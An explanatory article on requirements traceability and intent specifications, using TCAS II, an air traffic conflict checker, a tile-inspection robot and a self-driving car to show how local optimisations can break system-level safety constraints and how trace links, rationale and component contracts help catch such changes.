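# Requirements traceability as a guard against local optimisation that breaks system-level constraints

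## What is requirements traceability, and how can a local improvement break a system-level constraint?

In software and systems engineering, requirements traceability is the practice of recording where each requirement on a system came from and which parts of the system fulfil it. Someone who wants to change one of those parts years later can then look up what it is for. Aerospace and medical engineering companies have kept such records for decades, often because they were required to.

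The usual definition comes from a 1994 paper by Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein, who called traceability "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement". They meant tracing it back to its origins and forward through specification and development to the working system, including every later revision. Pinheiro, in *Requirements Traceability*, quotes the definition and emphasizes the word "describe". People can follow a requirement's history only if someone has recorded it, so much of traceability is record-keeping.

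The idea is much older than the definition. In a paper for the 1968 NATO software engineering conference, Brian Randell singled out three design projects whose systems contained "explicit traces of the design process", meaning that each system's structure showed how its designers had split up the problem. According to Jarke (1998), in *Requirements Tracing*, tracing became widespread because standards enforced it, starting with the US defence standard DoD 2167A in the 1980s, and these standards mostly concerned proof of compliance. Jarke found that many companies still saw traces as a costly defence against criticism and lawsuits. Engineers will not necessarily consult records kept for auditors before they change something.

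### From a constraint down to a line of code

A requirement is a statement of what a product must do or be, precise enough to test or measure. The ISO definition in SEBoK's *Stakeholder Requirements Definition*, an entry in an online handbook for systems engineers, covers constraints as well as functions. Engineers at NASA write requirements as "shall" sentences and break them down, level by level, until they apply to single components. A component is any part with its own job, such as a pump, a piece of software, or a human operator.

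A constraint limits how a system may do its work. A system-level constraint is one that the whole system must never violate, such as a minimum separation between aircraft.

Suppose an air traffic control centre wants a tool that checks a shortcut before the controller grants it to a pilot. The system-level constraint is that aircraft at the same height stay at least five nautical miles apart. From this constraint, the engineers derive a high-level requirement, which states what the software must do: the tool shall flag any shortcut that would bring the aircraft within five nautical miles of another during the next twenty minutes.

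Engineers can't write code directly from that sentence because it doesn't specify how the tool should find out, so they refine it into low-level requirements. DO-178C, the standard for software aboard civil aircraft, defines these as "software requirements from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information" (quoted in Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018, *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*). One such requirement for the invented tool might be to predict both flight paths, compute the distance between the two aircraft at regular time steps, and flag any distance under five miles.

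Using time steps is a design decision, and it brings a new requirement with it. The steps must be short enough that a conflict cannot slip between two of them. Say the engineers settle on ten seconds. This is a derived requirement: it arises from the design and does not follow directly from a higher requirement, none of which mentions time steps at all. (The glossary in NASA's *System Engineering Handbook* uses the term more widely, so that it also covers needs that headquarters implied but never stated.)

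Derived requirements are easy to lose. Under NASA's *Requirements Management*, engineers trace every requirement to a parent or mark it as self-derived and get agreement from the level above. If a requirement has neither a parent nor an accepted reason, they should assume either that the tracing went wrong or that the requirement is "gold plating", an extra that nobody needs and that they should delete. This is sensible, but a ten-second limit looks a lot like gold plating if nobody recorded the reason for it.

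A trace link is a recorded association between two of these items, for example between a function and the requirement it serves. The simplest kind, which Aravantinos and Diehl use as their example, is a comment containing the requirement's number, typed just above the function. In the invented tool it could look like this:

```
/* [REQ_123] */
bool find_conflict(Path a, Path b) { ... }
```

An engineer usually looks up the requirement and types the comment by hand. Larger projects collect these links in a traceability matrix, a table that lists each requirement with its design elements, code and tests. The links are rarely one to one. A requirement may need several functions, and a function may serve several requirements, so a comment that cites a single requirement number can be correct but incomplete.

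Even a link this crude is useful. As Aravantinos and Diehl point out, an engineer who cannot find a requirement for a piece of code may have found code that the system does not need, or code that does something nobody wanted. A requirement that no code points to is often one that somebody forgot to implement. NASA's software traceability rule, *SWE-052*, calls elements without a source "orphans", and project teams have to discuss each one and decide whether it is necessary. However, the link records only that somebody believed the function serves the requirement. Showing that the belief is right takes separate reasoning, called the satisfaction argument.

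### Which way a trace runs

The terms for the direction of tracing cause some confusion. In the definitions Pinheiro reports, forward tracing goes from a requirement to the components that implement it, and backward tracing goes from a requirement to its source, which may be a person, a law or an argument. He then loosens both definitions because, in practice, people start tracing from anywhere. For example, he also counts it as backward tracing when an engineer investigating an error works back from the faulty component to the requirement. NASA's rule uses "upward" and "downward" for much the same directions.

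Gotel and Finkelstein drew a second distinction, between what happened to a requirement before it entered the specification and what happened afterwards. Links from the earlier stage connect the requirement to its origin, and links from the later stage connect it to its implementation. Combining this distinction with the direction of the link gives the four kinds of link that Jarke lists.

| Kind of link | Runs from | Runs to | What people use it for |
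|---|---|---|---|
| Forward to requirements | Stakeholders' needs and technical assumptions | Requirement | Reassessing the requirement when a need or an assumption changes |
| Backward from requirements | Requirement | The people and reasons behind it | Checking that the requirement is the right one |
| Forward from requirements | Requirement | Responsible components | Assigning responsibility; seeing what a changed requirement will affect |
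| Backward to requirements | Component | Requirement | Verifying compliance; finding designs that no requirement calls for |

Most everyday uses of traceability start with a requirement. A customer changes it, and the developers want to know which code and tests they must revise. Protecting a system-level constraint starts with the code, when an engineer sees a way to improve a function. That engineer needs the last row of the table first and then the second, because the requirement alone may not reveal why it exists. In 1998 Jarke judged that engineers understood the implementation side of traceability much better than the origin side, which holds the reasons for requirements.

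### Why safety belongs to the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, argues that engineers cannot make a system safe by making each part good. "Safety is a system property, not a component property", she writes in her book *Engineering a Safer World*. The reason, according to *System safety engineering* (2014), a commentary on her work, is that accidents seldom come from one failed part and usually come from several incidents and unintended interactions.

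An article in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, contrasts safety with reliability, which a component can have by itself. A valve is reliable if it opens every time an operator commands it to. Whether it is safe to open depends on what is in the pipe and who is standing at the far end, which no one can determine by inspecting the valve. Engineers call properties like safety emergent, meaning that they belong to the combination of parts rather than to any single part.

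In systems theory, which Leveson builds on, a complex system is a hierarchy in which each level limits the freedom of the components below it. In the invented tool, the separation rule restricts which shortcuts the tool may pass as clear, and this in turn restricts how the programmer may write the distance check. The programmer can still store the positions differently or rewrite the whole loop in another language without bringing the aircraft closer together. Lengthening the time step could bring them closer, even though it looks like just another number to tune in the code.

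The limits are set at the system level, but the engineers who must respect them work on individual components. Leveson notes in *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of the same book, that hundreds and often thousands of engineers design a modern system, and that nobody can keep in mind everything a safe decision requires. Engineers are also unlikely to read through volumes of hazard analysis to find the lines that concern their own component. But every day they see their component's own measure of success, such as its speed, its cost or how many false alarms it raises. Local optimisation means improving a component by that measure.

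The same problem can occur at home. Someone seals every draught in a room to save on heating and blocks the wall vent that supplies air to an old gas heater. The heating bill falls, but the heater no longer gets enough air and begins to produce carbon monoxide.

The same thing can happen to the air traffic tool. The team that owns the distance check has a target for its running time. The function computes 120 distances for each pair of aircraft, one for every ten seconds of the twenty minutes. An engineer lengthens the step to a minute, so the function computes only 20 distances and runs about six times faster. The existing tests all pass, but they happen to use slow traffic on gently converging paths.

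Then a controller checks a shortcut that would put two airliners on a head-on course, each flying at 450 knots. They close at 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second, so they are within five miles of each other for only 40 seconds. With ten-second steps, at least three checks fall inside that window. With one-minute steps, the whole window can fall between two checks, and the tool would then report the shortcut as clear. For an encounter at a random moment, the chance of this is one in three.

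The new function computes every distance correctly, and by its team's own measure it is much better than before. But it violates an assumption that the original designers relied on. Leveson describes this as a common route to accidents, in which a design starts out safe and becomes unsafe when later changes violate the assumptions of the first hazard analysis. NASA's glossary defines an "optimal solution" as the feasible one that best meets the criteria "when balanced at a system level". By that standard, the faster function is not an improvement.

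### The claim for traceability

Traceability seems to offer a remedy. If every function is linked to the constraint it serves, an engineer changing the function, or a colleague reviewing the change, will find the constraint, see the conflict and stop the change before release. In the air traffic case, a link from the distance check to the ten-second limit, and from there to the separation rule, would have shown the relevant constraint to the person about to break it. Leveson wants specifications to map every design decision to the goals and constraints behind it and to make the reasons easy to retrieve. Her format for this is the intent specification.

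The claim is plausible but not obviously true, partly because a good test would have caught the same mistake. Repeatedly simulating one pair of fast aircraft meeting head-on would have been enough, and a test doesn't depend on anybody reading a comment. The case for trace links therefore has to rest largely on changes for which nobody has thought to write a test, or on how links help engineers work out which tests a change needs.

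The constraints that most need protecting can also be hard to trace. Pinheiro observes that it is very hard to say which component carries the traces of a performance requirement, because the requirement may not belong to any single component. Safety constraints will often have the same problem. When a constraint emerges from many parts, no single function is the natural place for a comment recording it, and someone has to decide how much of it each part is responsible for before anything can be linked.

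Traceability is also hard to maintain at scale, because projects maintain most links by hand. *ReqToCode* (2026) cites a study of 55 practitioners by Ruiz and colleagues, in which traceability still had a reputation as a costly manual chore and rapid development cycles frequently broke the links. A second practical difficulty is that conventional tools keep the links separate from the code, so a developer can delete a function that implements a requirement and get no warning from the traceability system.

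The second is learning, since a growing share of software gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from code written line by line. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers turn to neural networks for exactly those functions that they could not break down into low-level requirements. "The function shall recognise obstacles" can be a high-level requirement for such a network, but below it there are only training data, a network design and many numerical weights, and nobody could write a requirement for any single weight.

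## How does tracing a function upward catch a harmful change?

A trace link cannot stop anyone from changing a function. It can only lead people to the reasons why the function works as it does, and somebody then has to read those reasons and compare them with the change. Done properly, the check runs roughly like this:

1. An engineer proposes a change and describes what the function will do differently.
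2. The engineer follows the links from the function up to the design decision behind it, then to the system-level constraint, then to the hazard. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to an accident.
3. At each stop, the engineer reads the design rationale, which is the recorded reason for the decision, and the assumptions it rests on.
4. The engineer works out whether the changed function would still satisfy every constraint on the way up, and whether the assumptions are still true.
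5. The project accepts the change, rejects it, redesigns it or sends it to safety specialists for a new analysis.

Tracing a function upward sometimes takes five minutes. Leveson notes in *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* that tracing a software module upward also shows engineers whether it is safety-critical, and that many modules are not. For those that are, an ordinary traceability matrix leads the engineer to the right requirement but doesn't include the reasons for it.

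### Recording why as well as what and how

Leveson's remedy is the intent specification, a format she presented in *Intent specifications* (2000). Specifications usually go from general to detailed, with one level describing what the system does and the next describing how. Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist (2010) point out in *Semantic Decoupling* that nobody can infer a design's purpose from such a document. In an intent specification, each level also gives the reasons for the level below. The idea goes back to the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, whose "abstraction hierarchy" Leveson applied to requirements (*Rasmussen's legacy*, 2017).

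Her main example is TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system that most airliners carry as a backup to air traffic control. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses their replies to estimate how soon each could come dangerously close. It first issues a traffic advisory, which shows the pilot where the other aircraft is. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". TCAS II gives only vertical instructions.

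An intent specification has seven levels, numbered from zero.

| Level | What it contains | Example from TCAS II |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Program management | Project plans, safety plan, status | The safety plan |
| 1. System purpose | Goals, high-level requirements, constraints, hazards, assumptions about the surroundings | SC.7.1: avoid crossing manoeuvres if possible |
| 2. System design principles | The physical and engineering ideas behind the design | 2.36.2: the 600-foot rule |
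| 3. System architecture | What each component must do, as seen from outside | Alt_Separation_Test |
| 4. Design representation | Software and hardware design | Design of the module that runs the test |
| 5. Physical representation | Code, assembly instructions | The module's code |
| 6. Operations | Manuals, audits, error reports, change requests | Audits of how pilots use the system |

Each level describes the whole system from a different point of view, so level 2 isn't simply level 1 with more detail. Arrows in the text link the entries, and on a screen they are hyperlinks. Leveson says the format needs only the information a good detailed specification already contains, and that a text editor with hyperlinks is enough to write it. But the format puts the safety analysis next to the design decision it concerns, instead of in a separate hazard log.

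Requirement 1.18 shows how recording the reason for a requirement helps engineers change it later. TCAS must protect any two aircraft that approach each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. The requirement is followed by the assumption that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots and climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute. The limits are double these figures because two such aircraft may be heading toward each other. If airliners get faster, engineers can recalculate the limits. Without such notes, Leveson writes, numbers "tend to become 'gospel'" and people are afraid to change them. The record therefore also helps engineers make harmless changes that look risky.

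### Deleting the 600-foot rule

Suppose a programmer is tidying the TCAS code and finds a condition that compares the vertical distance to the other aircraft with 600 feet. Removing the condition would make the function shorter and easier to test, and nothing in the code explains the number.

The condition belongs to Alt_Separation_Test at level 3, which links up to design principle 2.36.2. This principle concerns altitude-crossing advisories, which make the higher of two aircraft end up below the other. TCAS must hold back such an advisory while the other aircraft is heading for the same altitude but is still more than 600 feet away vertically. The recorded assumption is that most aircraft in this situation are about to level off, and begin to do so before they come within 600 feet.

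A link from there leads to constraint SC.7.1, "Crossing Maneuvers must be avoided if possible". The reason, given in another design principle, 2.38, is that the other aircraft may manoeuvre in a way that thwarts the advisory. SC.7.1 refines SC.7, which prohibits TCAS from creating near misses, defined as hazardous vertical separations that would not have occurred without TCAS on board. SC.7 links to the first hazard on Leveson's list, a near midair collision that TCAS causes or contributes to.

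An invented example shows how the deletion could cause this. An airliner with TCAS flies level at 15,000 feet. A second aircraft is 1,400 feet below it, climbing at 60 feet per second and cleared only to 14,000 feet. The two will be closest in 30 seconds, which is the threshold for a resolution advisory at this altitude, according to a TCAS II booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator.

TCAS has no information about the 14,000-foot limit, so it assumes the second aircraft will keep climbing, which would put it 400 feet above the airliner's present altitude at the closest point. Suppose the airliner's pilot takes five seconds to react, then climbs or descends at 25 feet per second for the remaining 25 seconds, covering 625 feet. Climbing would leave 225 feet between the aircraft and descending would leave 1,025, so "descend" looks like the obvious choice without the 600-foot rule.

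But the second aircraft levels off at 14,000 feet, as its pilot had intended. The airliner has descended to 14,375 feet, so the two pass 375 feet apart. Without the TCAS advisory, they would have passed 1,000 feet apart. SC.7 prohibits this outcome. With the rule in place, TCAS waits because the second aircraft is still 1,400 feet away, and that aircraft stops climbing a few seconds later.

The real system could notice the level-off and reverse its advisory in time. However, SC.7.2 requires such reversals to be "extremely rare", so the programmer can't count on them. (Leveson admits in a footnote that this requirement is vague, and that she found no definition of "extremely rare" in the TCAS documents she had.)

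The programmer should therefore not delete the comparison, but can still tidy the code around it. A well-chosen simulation would also have exposed the problem, and the programmer can use the recorded assumption to choose which encounter to simulate, one with an aircraft that climbs fast and then levels off.

The assumption may also be out of date. If pilots in some region routinely levelled off later, with only 500 feet to go, TCAS could issue a crossing advisory just before the other aircraft stopped climbing. The rule would then need a new safety analysis even though nobody had changed the code.

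Neighbouring numbers can change as well. The same assumption refers to zthr, the fixed vertical distance TCAS uses to decide whether it needs an advisory. This is 750 to 950 feet in Leveson's specification, depending on altitude, and 600 to 800 feet in the FAA's booklet, which covers the later version 7.1. One case in the assumption is an aircraft that begins to level off after crossing zthr but before the 600-foot mark. That case cannot occur when zthr is 600 feet. An engineer who lowers zthr needs a link to find this out, because the name zthr doesn't show that the 600-foot rule depends on it.

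Tracing upward works here because a person chose the rule and could write down why. The reason is harder to write down when a computer produces collision-avoidance logic by optimisation, as *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) describes.

### Lowering the sensitivity to reduce needless alerts

The deletion had little in its favour except shorter code. Harmful changes are harder to catch when there is a good reason for them.

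Suppose pilots complain that TCAS interrupts them too often, and an engineer proposes lowering its sensitivity. The complaint is also about safety. According to the FAA, several manufacturers had collision-avoidance systems around 1970 that worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that these systems would raise so many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace that flight crews would stop trusting them.

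TCAS measures danger mainly in time, because a distance of five miles can be harmless at a low closing speed and alarming at a high one. Its measure is called tau, the approximate number of seconds until the two aircraft are closest:

tau = 3600 × range in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

The factor 3600 converts hours into seconds. Two aircraft five miles apart and closing at 600 knots have a tau of 3600 × 5 ÷ 600 = 30 seconds. With a threshold of 30 seconds, the advisory comes at five miles. If the engineer lowers the threshold to 20 seconds, it comes at 20 × 600 ÷ 3600, or about 3.3 miles. Fewer encounters reach the lower threshold, so needless alerts decrease, and by that measure the change succeeds.

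The threshold belongs to design principle 2.2.3, which describes a trade-off and links to both sides of it. SC.5 and SC.6 support having fewer alerts. SC.6, for example, requires that TCAS must not disrupt pilots and air traffic control during critical phases of flight. An engineer who read only these would approve the change. But the principle also links to requirement 1.18, which calls for protecting any two aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots.

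Suppose two aircraft are at the same altitude, and the same pilot as before reacts in five seconds and then climbs at 25 feet per second. A 30-second warning gives the pilot time to climb 625 feet, but a 20-second warning allows only 375. The FAA's booklet gives 400 feet as the target separation for TCAS at altitudes between 10,000 and 20,000 feet, so in this example the change reduces the separation to below the target. If both aircraft have TCAS, their systems coordinate so that one climbs while the other descends, which doubles the gap. But the other aircraft may be a small private plane that has a transponder but no TCAS.

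Leveson lists another constraint relevant to the change, which is that TCAS must issue its advisory while the pilot still has enough time to avoid the near collision. She adds that engineers must study human reactions and aerodynamics to determine how much time that is. The links she prints for principle 2.2.3 don't include this constraint, so an engineer who followed only those links could overlook it.

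TCAS already uses a 20-second threshold between 2,350 and 5,000 feet, which the engineer might cite in defence of the change. But other settings are also different at those altitudes. TCAS aims for a separation of 300 feet instead of 400, and the fixed distance at which it can issue an advisory even when the aircraft are closing slowly is 0.35 nautical miles instead of 0.80. Copying the low-altitude settings to higher altitudes would therefore change several numbers at once, each with its own justification.

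Unlike the 600-foot rule, this case has no obvious answer. An engineer can use the links to see both sides of the trade-off, but not to decide how many needless alerts are acceptable in exchange for ten seconds of warning. The engineer has to send the change to safety analysis or find another way to reduce the alerts. The developers of TCAS found other ways in version 7.0. They added a filter to reduce advisories about aircraft that will pass well to one side, and they let an aircraft in level flight wait a little longer, in some encounters, to see whether a fast-climbing neighbour levels off. These changes target needless alerts without shortening the warning in every encounter. It is unclear from the FAA's account whether trace links played any part in finding them.

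### When a function has no parent

Sometimes the engineer traces a function upward and finds nothing above it. NASA calls such a function an orphan, and it may be left over from an abandoned feature. Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson warn in *An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System* that engineers have sometimes left obsolete functions in a design for fear of breaking something, and that this has led to accidents.

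But a function can look like an orphan because someone searched in the wrong place. The robot in *Semantic Decoupling* was built to waterproof and inspect the roughly 17,000 heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the Space Shuttle. Its movement software accepts commands from a planning program ("computer mode") or from a person with a joystick. The table below simplifies the paper's traceability matrix, with four design principles as columns.

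| | Mode selection | Safety mode | Computer mode | Joystick mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement: operate automatically | X | | X | |
| Requirement: operate under manual control | X | | | X |
| Safety constraint: move only when commanded | | | X | X |
| Safety constraint: stop when commanded | X | X | | |

Safety mode stops the robot when something goes wrong and prevents it from moving again. Its only parent is the constraint that the robot must stop when commanded. No functional requirement calls for safety mode, so it has no mark in either of the first two rows. An engineer who checked only those rows would conclude that it was unnecessary.

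Derived requirements, like the ten-second step in the air traffic tool, cause a similar problem. An intent specification records them at level 2 with the reasons for them, and safety standards have separate rules for them. When a function has no parent, the engineer should therefore first look for a constraint, a design decision or a missing link, and remove the function only if the search finds nothing.

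### Keeping the cost of changes down

Repeating a full safety analysis after every change would be very expensive. Navarro and colleagues cite civil aviation data in which verification alone took up to 40% of a software project's cost. Leveson proposes using the links to find which parts of the original analysis a change affects, and repeating only those.

This saves little if every change affects everything, and one change to TCAS affected nearly everything. About four years after its designers finished the original requirements and design, experts realised that the other pilot might not follow an advisory, and that TCAS would then have to reverse the advisory it had given its own pilot. The new requirement forced extensive changes to the system and its software. Some introduced subtle errors that took years to find and fix.

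Navarro and colleagues therefore want engineers to use the traceability matrix while they are still designing. They call the underlying problem semantic coupling: requirements become entangled when they share design principles. In their notation,

{R} = [A]{DP}

where {R} is the list of requirements, {DP} is the list of design principles, and [A] is the matrix, with a mark wherever a principle helps to fulfil a requirement. If [A] has marks only on its diagonal, each requirement has a principle of its own, and engineers can change one without touching the others. Real systems almost never look like this. The next best case is a triangular matrix, with marks on the diagonal and on one side of it. Engineers can then settle the shared principles first and adjust the rest one by one. With marks on both sides of the diagonal, a change to one requirement can send them round in circles.

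In the robot, automatic and manual operation share only the mode selection. Once that is settled, the team can rewrite computer mode without changing joystick mode. Position-finding was harder to separate from movement, because the laser scanner worked only while the robot stood still. Any change to the movement software could therefore affect position-finding, and vice versa. A different positioning system would separate the two, although cost and available equipment would also influence the choice.

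The rule is stricter for safety constraints. Any change to a design principle linked to one must trigger an analysis, even if the functional requirements stay the same. All four design principles in the table above have a mark in a safety row, so any change to them would require an analysis. Engineers can therefore save work only by making each analysis smaller. If joystick mode changes, for instance, they can concentrate on whether the robot could move without a command.

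### Evidence from real projects

Most of the evidence that intent specifications work comes from the people who developed them. Navarro and colleagues write that many different aviation and space projects have used the method successfully, and that a commercial product is based on it. They don't report how many harmful changes it caught. They completed the top three levels for the robot, and they mention in their other paper on it that they altered the original software design to make it more interesting to study. In that paper they also list demonstrations of the specification language on a flight management system and an air traffic control upgrade. At least one tool is available for writing intent specifications, a package for the typesetting system LaTeX called *IntentSpec*.

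The TCAS example is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the chain from Alt_Separation_Test to the near-collision hazard is a reconstruction. Leveson and her students originally wrote a formal model of the collision-avoidance logic (level 3) to help with certification. She added levels 1 and 2 later, as an experiment to show it could be done. The original TCAS engineers therefore did not have the chain in this form when they made their changes.

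The formal model has a much better record. The FAA adopted it as the official specification, according to a presentation slide titled *TCAS specification*. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, reports that the FAA had used it for ten years to evaluate every change and upgrade to TCAS II before implementation. This is good evidence for checking a change against a model of the whole collision-avoidance logic, but weaker evidence for upward tracing, because engineers can run the model to see how a change affects TCAS without following a link to SC.7.

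## What does a trace link prove, and what does it leave unproved?

In TCAS, the trace links from the 600-foot rule up to SC.7 don't show that the rule works, or that it is enough to prevent near misses. Aravantinos and Diehl see traces as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, useful because they at least make people think about how to justify the code. Traces may not do even that, because DO-178C doesn't prescribe the order of the work. A team could write all the code first and add every link at the end, though Aravantinos and Diehl advise against it.

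*Advanced Traceability*, a chapter of the textbook *Requirements Engineering*, has a story about a defence contractor preparing for a traceability audit. A consultant found the requirements document spread along one side of the office floor and the code listing along the other, with string taped between them. An auditor could have checked that every requirement had a string, but couldn't have told from the string whether it led to the right function.

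### From a link to an argument

The same chapter gives the example of a military vehicle that must be able to cross "terrain type 4A". Three lower-level requirements link to this one: the vehicle must send power to all its wheels, have at least 25 cm of ground clearance and weigh no more than 1.5 tonnes. Someone who sees only the links can't tell whether these three are enough, or why the weight limit is 1.5 tonnes.

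The chapter's remedy, rich traceability, places a short explanation between the upper requirement and the lower ones. For example, terrain type 4A is soft wet mud that can support half a tonne per axle, so the weight limit for a vehicle with three axles is 1.5 tonnes. An engineer who wants to save money by removing an axle can then see that the limit would drop to one tonne.

The explanation is an informal satisfaction argument. The usual formal version comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, summarises the paper's definitions. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true in the world. A domain assumption describes how the world behaves with or without the machine. A specification describes something engineers can build directly, and it should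 help to satisfy the requirement.

If a system has several components, each with its own specification, the argument has this form:

S1, S2, …, Sn, D ⊨ R

S1 to Sn are the component specifications, D is the set of domain assumptions, and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊨ means "entail", so R is true whenever everything on the left is true. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde adds that the statements on the left must be consistent, because anything follows from a contradiction and two conflicting specifications would "prove" that the system is safe.

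Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use the example of a turnstile at a zoo entrance. The requirement is that entries must never exceed payments. The software gets a signal for each coin and each push on the barrier, but not for each entry, and it can lock the barrier. Its specification therefore has to say when to lock, for example whenever there have been as many pushes as coins. This keeps out people who haven't paid only because nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push it while it is locked. If the lock wears out and visitors can force it, people can get in without paying even though the software still meets its specification and every trace link is still correct.

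The formula also shows when a local change is harmless. If a team replaces component i, the new version still meets Si, and D is still true, then the left side still holds. R still follows, and nobody has to re-examine the other components. If the new version doesn't meet Si, R could still be true, but the old argument no longer supports it, and somebody has to redo the argument. The trace link from the component to R looks the same in both cases.

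### A filter that takes 0.3 seconds

For example, a self-driving car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) detects a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead. The requirement is that it stops before reaching the obstacle. It brakes at 8 m/s², so braking takes 20² ÷ (2 × 8) = 25 metres. This leaves 25 metres, or 1.25 seconds at that speed, for everything that has to happen before the car starts to slow.

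The engineers divide the 1.25 seconds among three components: 0.5 for perception, 0.35 for planning and 0.4 for the brakes. These limits are the component specifications. The domain assumptions include a road with enough grip for the braking rate. (A real design would leave a margin, which this one omits to keep the sums short.)

Passengers complain that the car brakes for plastic bags and clouds of steam. The perception team adds a filter that waits for several more camera images before it reports an obstacle. False alarms fall sharply, but perception now takes 0.3 seconds longer.

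| | Original design | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.5 s | 0.8 s |
| Planning | 0.35 s | 0.35 s |
| Brakes | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
| Total delay | 1.25 s | 1.55 s |
| Distance covered during the delay | 25 m | 31 m |
| Braking distance | 25 m | 25 m |
| Stopping distance | 50 m | 56 m |

The car now has only 19 metres left when it starts to brake. It reaches the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 19), or about 9.8 metres per second, which is 35 km/h. (Uber's test software used a similar delay, of one second, when one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.)

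The perception engineer would have learned beforehand from a bare link only that the function helps the car stop for obstacles. The filtered version still finds obstacles, and the engineer couldn't tell from the link that time matters. A careful engineer might ask about timing anyway.

A link that included the rationale would lead to a note that perception may use 0.5 of the 1.25 seconds available at this speed and distance. Anyone who reads the note and knows how slow the filter is can see the problem. But an engineer who has timed the filter only on a fast office computer may think it fits.

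With a checked contract, the engineer would find out automatically. A component contract states what a component guarantees to the rest of the system, given what it may assume about its surroundings. Here the perception component must report an obstacle within 0.5 seconds, and an automatic test on the car's own hardware measures this for every new version. The filtered version takes 0.8 seconds and fails. The rationale is still useful, because an engineer who sees only a failed test might think the 0.5-second limit is arbitrary and ask to have it raised.

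Even if a contract fails, engineers may be able to keep the filter by finding slack elsewhere in the system. Oertel and Rettberg's *Reducing Re-Verification Effort by Requirement-based Change Management* gives an example in which three components share a budget of 100 milliseconds, with limits of 30, 20 and 40. The first turns out to need 50, which brings the total to 110. But the third consists of two parts that need only 20 and 10, so the engineers can lower its limit to 30 and bring the total down to 100 without changing any code.

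The same could work for the car. If planning never takes more than 0.2 seconds and the brakes never more than 0.25, tightening both limits frees exactly the 0.3 seconds that the filter needs. Otherwise the company could limit the car to about 18.4 metres per second, or fit a sensor that detects obstacles from 56 metres. The perception team can't make any of these decisions alone.

### What contracts save, and what they cost

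Bate, Hawkins and McDermid (2003), in *A Contract-based Approach to Designing Safe Systems*, wrote contracts for a simplified aircraft system that releases stores (weapons and fuel tanks). The caller must wait at least 100 milliseconds after the previous release. In return, the store component guarantees to complete the release within 50 milliseconds and to check that the aircraft isn't on the ground. (The numbers are invented.) Engineers may redesign the component so that it performs better or worse than before, provided it still meets the contract. The effort of re-checking then depends more on the size of the change than on the size of the system.

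Oertel and Rettberg automate part of this checking. Their program determines whether the upper requirement allows every behaviour that the lower requirements allow. If it still does after a change, the change has no functional effects beyond that point. With links alone, they argue, engineers have to check every connected item by hand, because the links don't show where the effects stop. On a test model of an anti-lock braking system, the method saved more than 80% of the verification work for some changes. They say they would need to analyse more systems to get conclusive numbers.

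The savings require a lot of preparation. Engineers have to attach every requirement to a component and describe only what the component does at its interface. For the automatic check, they also have to write the requirements in a formal language.

### Five ways to fail with every link in place

Sometimes the constraint that matters was never written down, so no trace link can lead to it. If no requirement prohibits the car from braking hard without cause when a lorry is close behind, an engineer who removes the filter to save time won't find a requirement that the change violates. The usual remedy is hazard analysis, in which engineers start from possible accidents and work out which constraints would prevent them.

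Bate and colleagues start from the hazard that a store drops while the aircraft is on the ground. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that works down from a hazard to the combinations of faults that could cause it. They then add faults to the design of the store component, such as an ignored signal or an action that nothing triggered. Of the eight faulty behaviours they examine, two could cause the hazard: the component skips the check for weight on the wheels, or it goes ahead although there is weight on them. The contract rules out these two and tolerates the other six, which are faulty but not dangerous. This is a lot of work for one component and one hazard, and it covers only hazards that somebody has thought of.

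An assumption can also stop being true. Suppose the original car, without the filter, drives on a wet road where it can brake at only 5 m/s². Braking now takes 40 metres, which brings the stopping distance to 65 metres. The car reaches the obstacle at about 12 metres per second, faster than the car with the filter does on a dry road, although every component still meets its contract and no code has changed.

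According to *Advanced Traceability*, an outdated assumption caused accidents on the New York subway. The signalling software relied on a stopping distance that was correct at first, but the trains became heavier over the years and needed more distance to stop. The chapter recommends recording each assumption as a separate item and linking it to the arguments that use it, so that engineers can find which requirements are at risk when the assumption changes. Keeping this list takes less work than monitoring the assumptions on it. Someone who orders heavier trains has little reason to open the requirements for the signalling software, so the railway has to assign someone to compare the new trains with those requirements.

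Some assumptions are wrong from the start. Van Lamsweerde mentions an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. Its braking logic may have assumed that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway, which isn't true when the plane is aquaplaning.

Lower-level requirements can also be insufficient even if the components meet all of them. *Advanced Traceability* illustrates this, apparently by accident, in an example of how to write a satisfaction argument. A cooker must boil 10 litres of water in four minutes. According to the argument, either a 3-kilowatt electric plate or a gas ring with enough gas pressure can do this. But in four minutes a 3-kilowatt plate delivers 720 kilojoules, which is enough to warm the water by about 17°C. Boiling it from room temperature in that time would take about 14 kilowatts, even if no heat escaped, so the argument for the electric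 plate is wrong.

Still, the mistake is visible only because there is an argument to check. In the bare-link version of the cooker example, the plate, the ring and the gas pressure all link to the boiling requirement, and nothing indicates that the plate is supposed to be enough on its own.

Contracts can be incomplete in the same way. If the car's perception contract specifies only the 0.5 seconds, a fast filter that discards cyclists along with the plastic bags would satisfy it. If engineers can split the requirement into contracts, someone has to check, by calculation, review or computer, that the contracts together entail it.

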